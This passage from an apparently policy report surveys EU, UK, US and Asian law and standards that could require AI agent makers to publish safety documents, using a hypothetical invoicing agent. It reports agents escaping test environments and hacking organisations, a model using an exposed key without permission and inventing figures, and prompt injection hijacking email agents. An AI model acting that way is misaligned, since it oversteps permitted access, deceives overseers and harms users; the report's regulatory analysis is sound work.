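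The Data Protection Commission disclosed that several companies had planned to train AI models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages. It told them this would break the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. Several also promised not to train on especially sensitive data, such as health records. The regulator is still in talks about this and other issues.

This was a real gain for privacy, but the regulator did not name the companies or ask them to publish anything about their agents. A person choosing an email agent cannot tell from the statement which developers had intended to train on users' emails, or which have made the promise. A compulsory public entry on data use would have made each company state its plan before launch.

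### Liability and cybersecurity law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so people can claim compensation for harm from a defective agent without proving that its maker was careless. It covers death, injury, property damage, and the loss of data that the victim did not use for work.

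Agents often cause purely financial losses, which the directive does not cover. It would not help a traveller whose AI agent booked the wrong flight, or help Ashdown recover a mistaken payment. It might, however, help a family whose agent deleted their photographs.

Where the directive does apply, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. That could reveal test results, but only after someone has been harmed and sued. The directive also gives companies an indirect reason to publish warnings, because a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider its instructions and how the company presented it. But a company may say as little as possible for fear that a list of known failures would help claimants.

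The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to requiring disclosure about prompt injection. From 11 December 2027, makers of products with digital elements must give users security information, including any known or foreseeable circumstances that may create significant cybersecurity risks. For an email agent, a malicious email is such a circumstance. Makers must also keep a technical file with a risk assessment and test reports for the authorities. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours.

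This law covers an email program that people install and the maker's own remote services that the program needs to work. It generally does not cover software that customers use only through a website. An installed email client with an agent would therefore be covered, but Clerk might not be if customers open the accounting package in a browser, even though the two could have the same model and powers.

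It is also unclear how the law's ban on selling products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities" applies to prompt injection, which nobody can fully prevent. A strict reading would keep most email agents off the market, while a lenient one would let a company mention prompt injection in general terms without saying how often attacks succeed.

### Is consumer law ready for agents?

EU consumer law already forbids traders from misleading people or hiding important information from them. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for a Brussels think tank, argues that this law assumes a person makes each purchase. Many of its rules concern what that person sees on a screen, but nobody sees a screen when an agent buys through a direct connection between two computers. Busch concludes that complying with some of these rules then becomes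 "structurally impossible".

A consumer must expressly acknowledge the obligation to pay before buying online, but EU law does not settle whether an agent can do this for them. The rules on manipulation protect people from deceptive website designs but offer no equivalent protection when a seller tricks an agent with prompt injection. Existing rules also leave it largely unclear who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

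Busch wants lawmakers to decide whether contracts made through agents are valid, and companies to build information duties, consent and redress into the technical protocols that agents use. Machine-readable information would help an agent compare hotels. It is compatible with a written disclosure for people, who still need something to read when deciding whether to trust the agent.

The paper also argues for proportionate rules, since an agent that asks for confirmation at every step differs from one that acts alone. This is reasonable, but lighter duties for agents that ask could encourage companies to add confirmation boxes that nobody reads. CERRE sees the planned Digital Fairness Act as the opportunity to make these changes, and thinks acting too late is now a bigger danger than acting too early.

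### What UK regulators have said

The UK's four main digital regulators work together through the DRCF. They are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator, Ofcom. Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), clarifies how existing law applies to personal AI agents, meaning those that act for an individual.

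On 16 November, the four regulators wrote to ministers about the same products. Their letter, published by the DRCF (2026), describes their joint work and what they expect of companies. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open" across the regulators. According to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, which relies on two other published accounts of the letter, companies must meet their legal obligations before launch and assess changes to a product afterwards. They should also address fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations, and make sure users stay in control and clearly understand the risks.

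As KBY Technologies describes it, the letter creates no new rules. A company would not break the law by ignoring the request to talk to regulators early, but it would break the law by launching without a licence it needed.

**Consumer protection.** *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (CMA, March 2026) is guidance for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. It makes a business responsible for its agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. The business should test the agent before use, monitor it, have a person check its decisions and fix problems quickly. It should tell customers they are dealing with an AI if this might affect their decisions. Breaking consumer law can lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

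The guidance calls for testing but not for publishing the results. The closest it comes to public disclosure is an example in which the operator of an agent that finds the cheapest deals should state how much of the market the agent searched and any limits on its results. According to the law firm Ashurst, a separate CMA policy paper gives a similar example of a shopping and finance agent, with safeguards that include clear disclosure and mandatory confirmation.

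On 24 November, the day Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK, the CMA (2026) said companies that supply agents to consumers should explain an agent's risks and limitations when people sign up. While people are using the agent, companies should explain the effect of giving it more access or autonomy. The CMA also said that marketing must match the terms and conditions, and that the terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta changed its terms after talks with the CMA, which did not say what the changes were.

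This is the strongest UK basis for an agent safety document. Consumer law forbids companies to leave out key information, and the CMA plainly considers an agent's limits and level of access important. But RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the March guidance is not legally binding. A court would have to decide whether consumers needed to know about, for instance, a 3% attack success rate. Meta could also put its explanations on a series of settings screens, which would help users but give researchers no stable document to compare.

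**Finance.** The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), also on 24 November. Stan (2026) explains in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that the important step is from giving information to acting. A company whose agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions must work out whether it needs authorisation, and calling itself a technology provider does not exempt it. Marlpit would have to work this out for Clerk, which schedules payments from customers' bank accounts.

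*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that regulated firms must be able to show that they understand an agent's autonomy, its risks and the controls it needs, even if another company supplied it. The FCA also expects AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of their financial information and advice. A disclaimer might warn only that the agent can make mistakes, as Marlpit's empty entries did. A firm's evidence that it understands the agent is closer to what a buyer needs, but it goes to the regulator.

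**Personal data.** The ICO's call for evidence on agents ran from 8 October to 20 November. Heaton (2026) writes in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the regulator has also contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards. Ten large AI developers have made or promised changes to how they handle personal data, including clearer explanations of how they use it in training. Those promises mostly concern models, and the regulator says it will check whether the companies keep them.

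The table separates legal duties from the regulators' expectations.

| Regulator | What the law requires | What the regulator expects |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | No misleading claims or omissions; fair terms | Explanations of risks, limits, access and autonomy; testing and human checks by businesses that use agents |
| FCA | Authorisation for regulated activities; firms it regulates must avoid foreseeable harm and inform consumers | Clear disclaimers from AI providers; preparation for customers who use agents |
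| ICO | A lawful reason to use personal data, privacy notices, and an assessment of high-risk uses | Cooperation with its inquiries; further expectations may follow the call for evidence |
| All four | Compliance with existing law before launch | Early and open contact; users who stay in control and understand the risks |

UK law often holds the business that uses an agent responsible for it. Heaton stresses that under data protection law, responsibility stays mostly with that business rather than the company that built the tool. Ashdown is therefore responsible for an agent whose scaffold it cannot inspect. This gives business customers a good reason to demand a safety document, but a firm of twelve people has little power to insist on one.

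Consumer law doesn't help Ashdown much, because it protects people who buy for private purposes. Other rules forbid misleading advertising to businesses but, unlike consumer law, impose no comparable duty to volunteer important information. A family that uses an AI travel agent on a phone is therefore better protected than a joinery that gives similar software access to its bank account.

### The smallest changes that would make it compulsory

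EU lawmakers could add one paragraph to Article 50 of the AI Act. It would require the provider of any AI system that can take lasting actions through tools to publish the instructions for use that Article 13 already describes for high-risk systems. The list of contents, the authorities and the fines already exist, so this would need much less new law than a separate regulation for agents. Marlpit would have to publish its intended uses, test results and oversight measures. Lawmakers would still need to add each tool's rights, and whether users can undo its actions, to the list.

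The Commission could not do this alone. It can add uses to Annex III, but only in the areas already listed there and only if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. Those limits would exclude most accounting agents. It can also update Annex XII, and could add hijacking tests to the information that model developers give to companies like Marlpit. This would be quicker, but Ashdown would not see the results.

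The main obstacle in the EU is political. Parliament and the member states have just delayed and simplified the Act's documentation duties, and small software companies would object to a new one. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by exempting read-only agents and by accepting a short standard form.

In the UK, Parliament could amend the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lists the information a trader must give when offering a product at a stated price, such as its main characteristics. Parliament could add to that list a link to a published safety document, in a form set by the CMA, for any product that uses AI to act on the consumer's behalf. The requirement would also have to cover agents that companies supply for free, or the largest developers could avoid it.

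This would cover Muse and other personal agents, but not Clerk, which Marlpit sells to businesses. To protect firms like Ashdown, Parliament would have to extend the duty to cover sales to small businesses. The FCA could act sooner by adding a similar requirement to its own rules, but those rules would bind Marlpit only if scheduling payments turned out to need authorisation.

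## Which laws in the United States and Asia could require it?

American law would not make Marlpit publish a safety document about Clerk either. California and New York require some AI developers to publish safety information, but only about the largest models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against a company of almost any size that misleads its customers, but it has no general rule requiring companies to publish safety tests.

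### What California makes developers publish

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

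Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part and what else it did to follow its own safety framework. All this can go in a system card, so a developer that already publishes one may have little to add.

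Large developers must publish the framework too. It explains how they measure and reduce catastrophic risk, use outside assessors, respond to incidents and protect their models from theft. They must review it every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from these documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A rule for agents could copy this requirement.

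Large developers must report on "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaped the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A hijacked payment agent might meet the theft condition, but if the attackers took $1,000 from each customer, they would have to rob more than a million customers in one incident to reach the damage threshold.

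Under SB 53, only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A smaller frontier developer that skipped its transparency report would break the law but face no civil penalty under that clause. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit may deter it more than the fine.

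### What New York adds

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers revise it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the revised version on 27 March 2026, and that it closely follows California's SB 53 in many respects. The table compares SB 53 with New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending bill as lawmakers introduced it in January.

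| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| What they publish | Transparency report; safety framework if large | The same |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
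| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Registration | None | Large developers file their owners and contacts, and renew every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also exempt incident reports from public records requests, so buyers will see only periodic summaries without names.

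The bigger difference is that New York's regulator can add to the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the regulator's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad, and the bill expressly mentions new reporting or publication requirements. The regulator could perhaps require OpenAI to publish how often hidden instructions hijack its models. But it could not require the same of Marlpit, because its rules must stay within the purpose of the Act, which is about frontier models.

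### Why both laws miss most embedded agents

Marlpit rents its model from Oriel and has never trained one, so it is not a frontier developer, however capable its agent is. Higher revenue would not change that, because the $500 million annual revenue test applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model. HubSpot's revenue is far above that threshold, but Staufer and colleagues found that its Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models.

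A software company that adjusts a rented model would probably fall outside both laws as well. They define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the 10²⁶ threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards that threshold, but fine-tuning a model to read invoices takes a tiny fraction of that computing power.

Companies that do train frontier models can still launch an agent without reporting on it. They must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. If OpenAI gave an existing model access to users' bank accounts, the agent would become much more dangerous, but the model would be the same and the law would not clearly require a new report. The rule would not cover most of the changes that should lead Marlpit to revise its document.

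The ban on false statements has a similar gap. A frontier developer must not mislead people about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large one must also not mislead them about whether it follows its framework. A false claim that an email agent ignores hidden instructions would usually fall outside the ban, because the resulting harm, such as a few leaked bank statements, would not be catastrophic.

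If SB 53 covered Oriel, Marlpit would still gain a contact there and a public statement of the model's intended uses and restrictions that it could cite, but Ashdown would learn nothing about Clerk.

New York's lawmakers rewrote their law in early 2026, when agents were already common in office software, but it still regulates models. In SB 53, California's legislature accepted that smaller companies' models might one day need further legislation, but that too is about models. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is more relevant to agents, although it requires no disclosure. Under it, a company sued over harm done by its AI cannot argue in its defense that the AI acted autonomously.

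### Has federal law overridden the states?

Both state laws still appear to be in full force. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. President Trump has tried to limit state regulation of AI, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An order like this cannot repeal a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

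In March, Cooley described California and New York as leading "in the absence of federal legislation". In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Congress was still drafting bills in October and that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules. The main federal step of the summer was an executive order of 2 June, which sets up a voluntary framework for developers of the most advanced models, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Because the framework is voluntary, a court would have little reason to find that a state law conflicts with it.

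Each state can also accept incident reports made under any federal rules that are at least as strict as its own, though New York would still ask for a copy. Neither law has a similar arrangement for transparency reports. If Congress replaced both laws with a weaker one, the public could lose those reports as well.

### How the FTC can act without a disclosure law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, whether or not the company meant to. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

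Suppose Marlpit sold Clerk in the United States and advertised that malicious emails could not trick it. That claim would be false, because 12 of 400 attacks worked in Marlpit's own tests. If Marlpit had run no tests, the claim would still be deceptive, because Marlpit would have no basis for it. "Clerk always asks before it pays" would also be deceptive, since Clerk pays bills of up to £250 without asking.

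A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no claim. The FTC has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that customers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. A company might meet this test if it released a payment agent with no spending cap after finding in tests that the agent often paid bills twice. Small losses can add up to a substantial injury if they affect enough customers.

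The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, so a joinery in Ohio might get help that UK consumer law does not offer Ashdown. But the agency usually acts after harm has occurred, one company at a time. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Instead it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Such an order could require a company to test its agent and publish the results. This is probably the closest the FTC could come to requiring an agent safety document without a new rule.

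The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has argued for a narrow reading of unfairness. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, describes the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented from the settlement with the company. He wrote that unfairness requires proof of substantial and unavoidable injury, and that the agency should not penalise a developer because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool. The FTC, by then under Ferguson, cancelled the settlement at the end of 2025.

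If an agent paid the wrong supplier by mistake, the FTC would have an easier case than it had against Rytr, because the product itself would have caused the loss. Prompt injection is harder because a criminal has to send the malicious email, so Marlpit could quote Ferguson's dissent in its defence. The FTC could reply that the criminal is attacking Marlpit's customer, whereas Rytr's customers would have been deceiving other people.

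### Ferguson on agents and audit trails

Ferguson was much firmer about agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. He objected to language that treats an agent as a person, because companies can use such language to avoid blame for results they caused. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" He opposed new laws for now and wanted to see first whether existing consumer protection and product liability law was enough.

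He also remarked that "audit trails tell the real story". A remark at an event binds nobody and Section 5 does not mention logs, so Zweifel-Keegan goes too far in thinking that this creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the software enforced. Keeping such logs is still a good idea. If Clerk underpaid an American supplier, its log would show whether Ashdown had set the wrong limit or Marlpit's code had failed to apply the right one. Only an investigator would see that log, so it would not help a buyer choose an agent.

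Criminal law is less suited to agents than consumer law is. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws do not extend easily to what agents do. To violate the main federal statute, a person must "intentionally access" a computer. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack, prosecutors may be unable to show that anyone intended it.

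### The inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR

In July, news emerged that OpenAI's agents had, during testing, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. According to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a senior FTC official said Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the attack made the matter more urgent. Ferguson had suggested that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in a security test end up hacking someone.

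The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency had opened the inquiry in the summer. An official told Reuters that the agency would also demand information from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

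On 14 October, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Outside organisations were to receive demands later. The agency also asked for marketing materials and details of privacy policies, which suggests that it wants to compare what the companies knew with what they told customers. Evaluators' records would help with that comparison. But if companies come to expect that outside testers will provide evidence against them, they may hire fewer testers or let them write less down.

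The inquiry may do little for people who use an email agent. The incidents mostly involved unreleased models in tests, and the FTC does not normally publish what it collects. Users would learn something if the agency sued, settled or issued a report.

State authorities can also act on false safety claims without a law about AI. On the day of the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

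It isn't clear that SB 53 would have required a report on the Hugging Face attack, because an agent could break into another company's systems without causing a "critical safety incident" as the law defines it. The law lists four kinds. Two require a death or bodily injury, and one requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

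### The White House commitments

The day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The four-point plan focuses on independent audits and strong internal controls. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes it as voluntary safety standards, signed amid growing calls for tighter limits on powerful AI.

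Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce "morally binding" commitments, even though the phrase normally means that nobody can sue, because a company that makes a public promise and breaks it may have deceived its customers. The argument is sound in principle, but it works best for precise promises. If a company promised an independent audit by a certain date and never held one, the FTC could prove the breach. A promise of "robust internal controls" would be much harder to enforce, and companies know this when they word their commitments.

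A signatory could also commission a thorough audit and withhold it from the public, as Perplexity did for ten months with its audit of Comet. Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow and HubSpot did not sign, so the commitments do not cover much of the office software in which people use agents.

In October, the government came closer to issuing an order when its new Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, announced that AI companies must immediately give notice of incidents and fix them, according to Curi. This could alert officials to failures sooner, but buyers need the information before an incident.

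### Does punishing false claims reward silence?

If the law punishes false statements about safety but doesn't require safety disclosures, a cautious lawyer might advise every client to say as little as possible. A company that publishes a 3% attack success rate, for example, gives regulators a number to check, and that number could turn out to be false. Its competitors can avoid that risk by not publishing a rate.

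Companies' current disclosures are consistent with this worry. Salesforce reveals that an outside firm tested Agentforce but not what it found, while OpenAI published a table showing that its own agent failed against a third of the attacks in one set. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed incidents of the kind the FTC is now asking about. *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) describes six more cases that OpenAI reported in September. In one, a model answering a routine question used an exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures it needed and invented them. A software company reading the news that autumn could easily conclude that disclosing such incidents leads to subpoenas.

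That conclusion may be wrong. The inquiry began before those six disclosures, and Hugging Face was unlikely to overlook an attack on its own systems. Companies that want customers will also usually have to describe their agents as safe or secure in some form. Each such claim needs a reasonable basis, so companies have a legal reason to run tests even if they keep the results private.

Failing to warn customers about a danger can also be illegal in itself. In a 1984 case, the FTC found that International Harvester had acted unfairly, though not deceptively, by not adequately warning farmers that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors. A developer that knew its agent was paying bills twice and warned nobody would be in a similar position. Publishing the problem would help its defence, because customers can more reasonably avoid a danger they know about.

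These replies work better for serious known dangers than for ordinary test results. The FTC is unlikely to treat an unpublished 3% attack success rate as unfair when most of the industry publishes no rate. A company can also avoid learning about a danger by never testing its agent for prompt injection. If it also never claims that the agent resists prompt injection, the FTC would have to build a case on injuries that had already happened.

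California's legislature reached a similar view about models, finding that developers' voluntary reports were not "consistent and sufficient". SB 53 therefore requires developers to publish reports and bans false statements. It also protects statements that a developer made in good faith and with good reason, so an honest mistake is not a violation. For agents, the law only bans false statements, through Section 5. A short list of compulsory entries, with the same protection for honest mistakes, would remove most of the advantage of saying nothing.

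### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates AI mainly by its use, much as the EU does. Companies must tell users in advance that a product relies on generative or "high-impact" AI. High-impact uses include hiring, loan decisions, healthcare and energy supply, but not ordinary email or invoicing. For high-impact uses, a company must manage risks, be able to explain results, protect users, have people supervise the system and document what it has done. The Act's enforcement decree requires companies to post the main points online, except for trade secrets, which makes it one of the few laws to require something like a public safety document. Companies must separately assess and reduce the risks of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. Fines go up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period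 of at least a year. Clerk's maker would probably have to publish the document for a version that ranked job applicants in Seoul, but for the version that pays suppliers it would only have to tell users about the AI.

China regulates agents that serve the public partly through its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Article 10 requires providers to state publicly who a service is for and which occasions and purposes it suits. This applies even to an ordinary consumer agent if it generates text for the public, but it covers only one field of an agent safety document, intended uses. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The measures were written for systems that produce content, so they do not require providers to disclose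 what an agent can send, buy or delete. They also exempt companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public, which would exclude an agent a firm built only for its own accounts department. Singapore has a framework specifically for agents, but it is voluntary.

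## Which standards and voluntary schemes could require it?

No widely used standard or certificate requires Marlpit to publish a safety document about Clerk. Voluntary schemes still matter because a large customer, an insurer or an app store can refuse to deal with a company that ignores them. The schemes that already have this power mostly examine how a company is run, and the few that test agents keep most of the results private.

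### NIST's agent initiative

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives the reason as a worry about adoption: if people doubt that agents are reliable, and agents cannot easily connect to other systems, fewer companies will use them. The initiative has three parts:

- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards, writes voluntary guidelines and promotes American leadership in international standards bodies.
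- **Open protocols.** NIST looks for obstacles that stop agents from working together, and the National Science Foundation funds open-source projects.
- **Research.** NIST studies agents' security and how they can prove their identity.

The research part of NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) is the most promising for buyers because it includes security evaluations to inform "consumer comparison". If NIST tested several finished products in the same way, buyers could rank them, which they cannot do with developers' own scores. But the plan doesn't require developers to publish anything.

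Much of NIST's work on agents since then has been about identity. Its February concept paper covers how to identify an agent, authorise it, audit it and prove afterwards what it did. Rushali (2026), who writes for the agent security vendor Akto, notes in *NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative (CAISI)* that the paper favours extending existing login standards over inventing new ones. NIST returned to identity on its blog in August, and again in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). This work would help Marlpit fill in the entries on logins and identification, but even perfect credentials don't stop an agent from following instructions in a malicious email.

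In November, NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May workshop about AI incidents that more than 400 people attended. The report lists future work on sharing information about incidents and on clarifying what model developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. Marlpit would benefit from clearer responsibilities because it depends on Oriel and Stanchion.

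None of these publications appears to recommend or require a public safety document about an agent. But in January, NIST asked the industry about documentation, so it has at least considered the subject.

SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) quotes Gunter Ollmann of Cobalt Labs, which tests clients' security by attacking their systems. Ollmann welcomed the initiative but said that "standards alone will not prevent abuse", and he also wants continuous testing under attack. Cobalt Labs would profit from such testing, but NIST's own hijacking tests support his point, since new attacks worked far better than known ones against an unchanged agent.

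### Why CAISI became CAISSI

The NIST centre in charge of the initiative was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The second change almost certainly follows from an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". It applied to every federal department and agency, but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some still used "AI" in December.

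As Giella explains, "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. NIST's recent documents also use the term for ordinary AI. NIST's October definition of an "SI agent" closely matches its January definition of an AI agent, and the office manager's email agent fits both. A buyer could easily skip guidance on "SI agents" because they think it concerns some future technology.

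### The October incident practices

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents with agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls them the government's most detailed security guidance for the isolated environments in which developers test models. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had disclosed that their models had escaped from such environments and hacked real organisations. The practices are voluntary, like the White House commitments of September.

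NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) arranges its practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The preparation stage includes giving an agent only the access its task requires, limiting its network connections to an approved list, building a quick way to stop it, and scoring incidents by severity. Companies should also work with independent auditors and give outsiders a way to report problems. Marlpit could describe most of these measures in a safety document, but the practices are mainly about having them in place.

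The three practices in the reporting stage are coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. This is the closest NIST has come to asking for public disclosure in its work on agents. But incident reports would not help a buyer choose between two agents that have had no incidents.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They "may also apply" to deployers. But when NSA (2026) announced them, it strongly encouraged all organisations that use the technology to adopt them.

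The definition of an incident is a more serious limit for email agents. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. Under a footnote, actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, because an attacker instructed them. If Clerk made a large unauthorised payment through its own error, that could be a control incident, since the agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. If a hidden line in a plumber's email led the office manager's agent to forward bank statements, that would not be a control incident, though it could still count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

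The distinction is useful to researchers who want to know how often agents exceed their limits without an attacker, but less useful to customers, who lose the same data whether or not an attacker was involved. A company could follow the reporting practices fully and never disclose a successful prompt injection.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies tell companies to coordinate with affected parties, but victims have no way to make them do so.

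### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 certify

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certified company must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and keep reviewing its own work. An outside auditor checks records and interviews staff, returns every year, and repeats the full audit every three years.

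An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, and the company has to justify leaving any out. One control covers giving users the information they need, and another covers telling them about incidents. These could support an agent safety document, but the company largely decides what its users need to know, so an auditor might accept either Marlpit's full document or a short help page, as long as it satisfied Marlpit's own policy.

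SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls over a service. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system does its work completely and accurately). A Type 1 report examines whether the controls were suitably designed as of a particular date. A Type 2 report also examines whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, so it is the better one to ask for.

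Neither standard specifies how many attacks to try or what success rate an agent must stay below. Marlpit could therefore meet both whether attacks on Clerk succeeded 3% or 30% of the time. Its ISO auditor would check that Marlpit had a process for assessing risks such as prompt injection, but Marlpit could decide that the risk was acceptable. Its SOC 2 auditor might check that only approved staff could change Clerk's code. Some companies commission attack tests as evidence for a SOC 2 report. These tests may include prompt injection, so a buyer should ask what the testers attacked.

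Both are still worth having, because a company that cannot control who edits its code cannot keep an agent safe, whatever its test results. But most of the agents Staufer and colleagues surveyed came with some compliance standard, so such a certificate hardly helps a buyer tell one agent from another.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, introduced the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor reviews the applicant's policies and controls. Outside testers try prompt injection and other attacks on the agent, and check for harmful answers, invented facts and unsafe tool calls.

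| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How a company manages AI | Controls over a service | An agent and the controls around it |
| Attack tests on the agent | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Frequency | Audit every year, full renewal every three | Usually every year | Tests every three months, renewal every year |
| What the public normally sees | The certificate and its scope | That a report exists | The certificate and the list of requirements |

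Quarterly testing suits agents much better than an annual audit. But Marlpit might release several versions of Clerk between tests, so a buyer would need to know which version the testers attacked.

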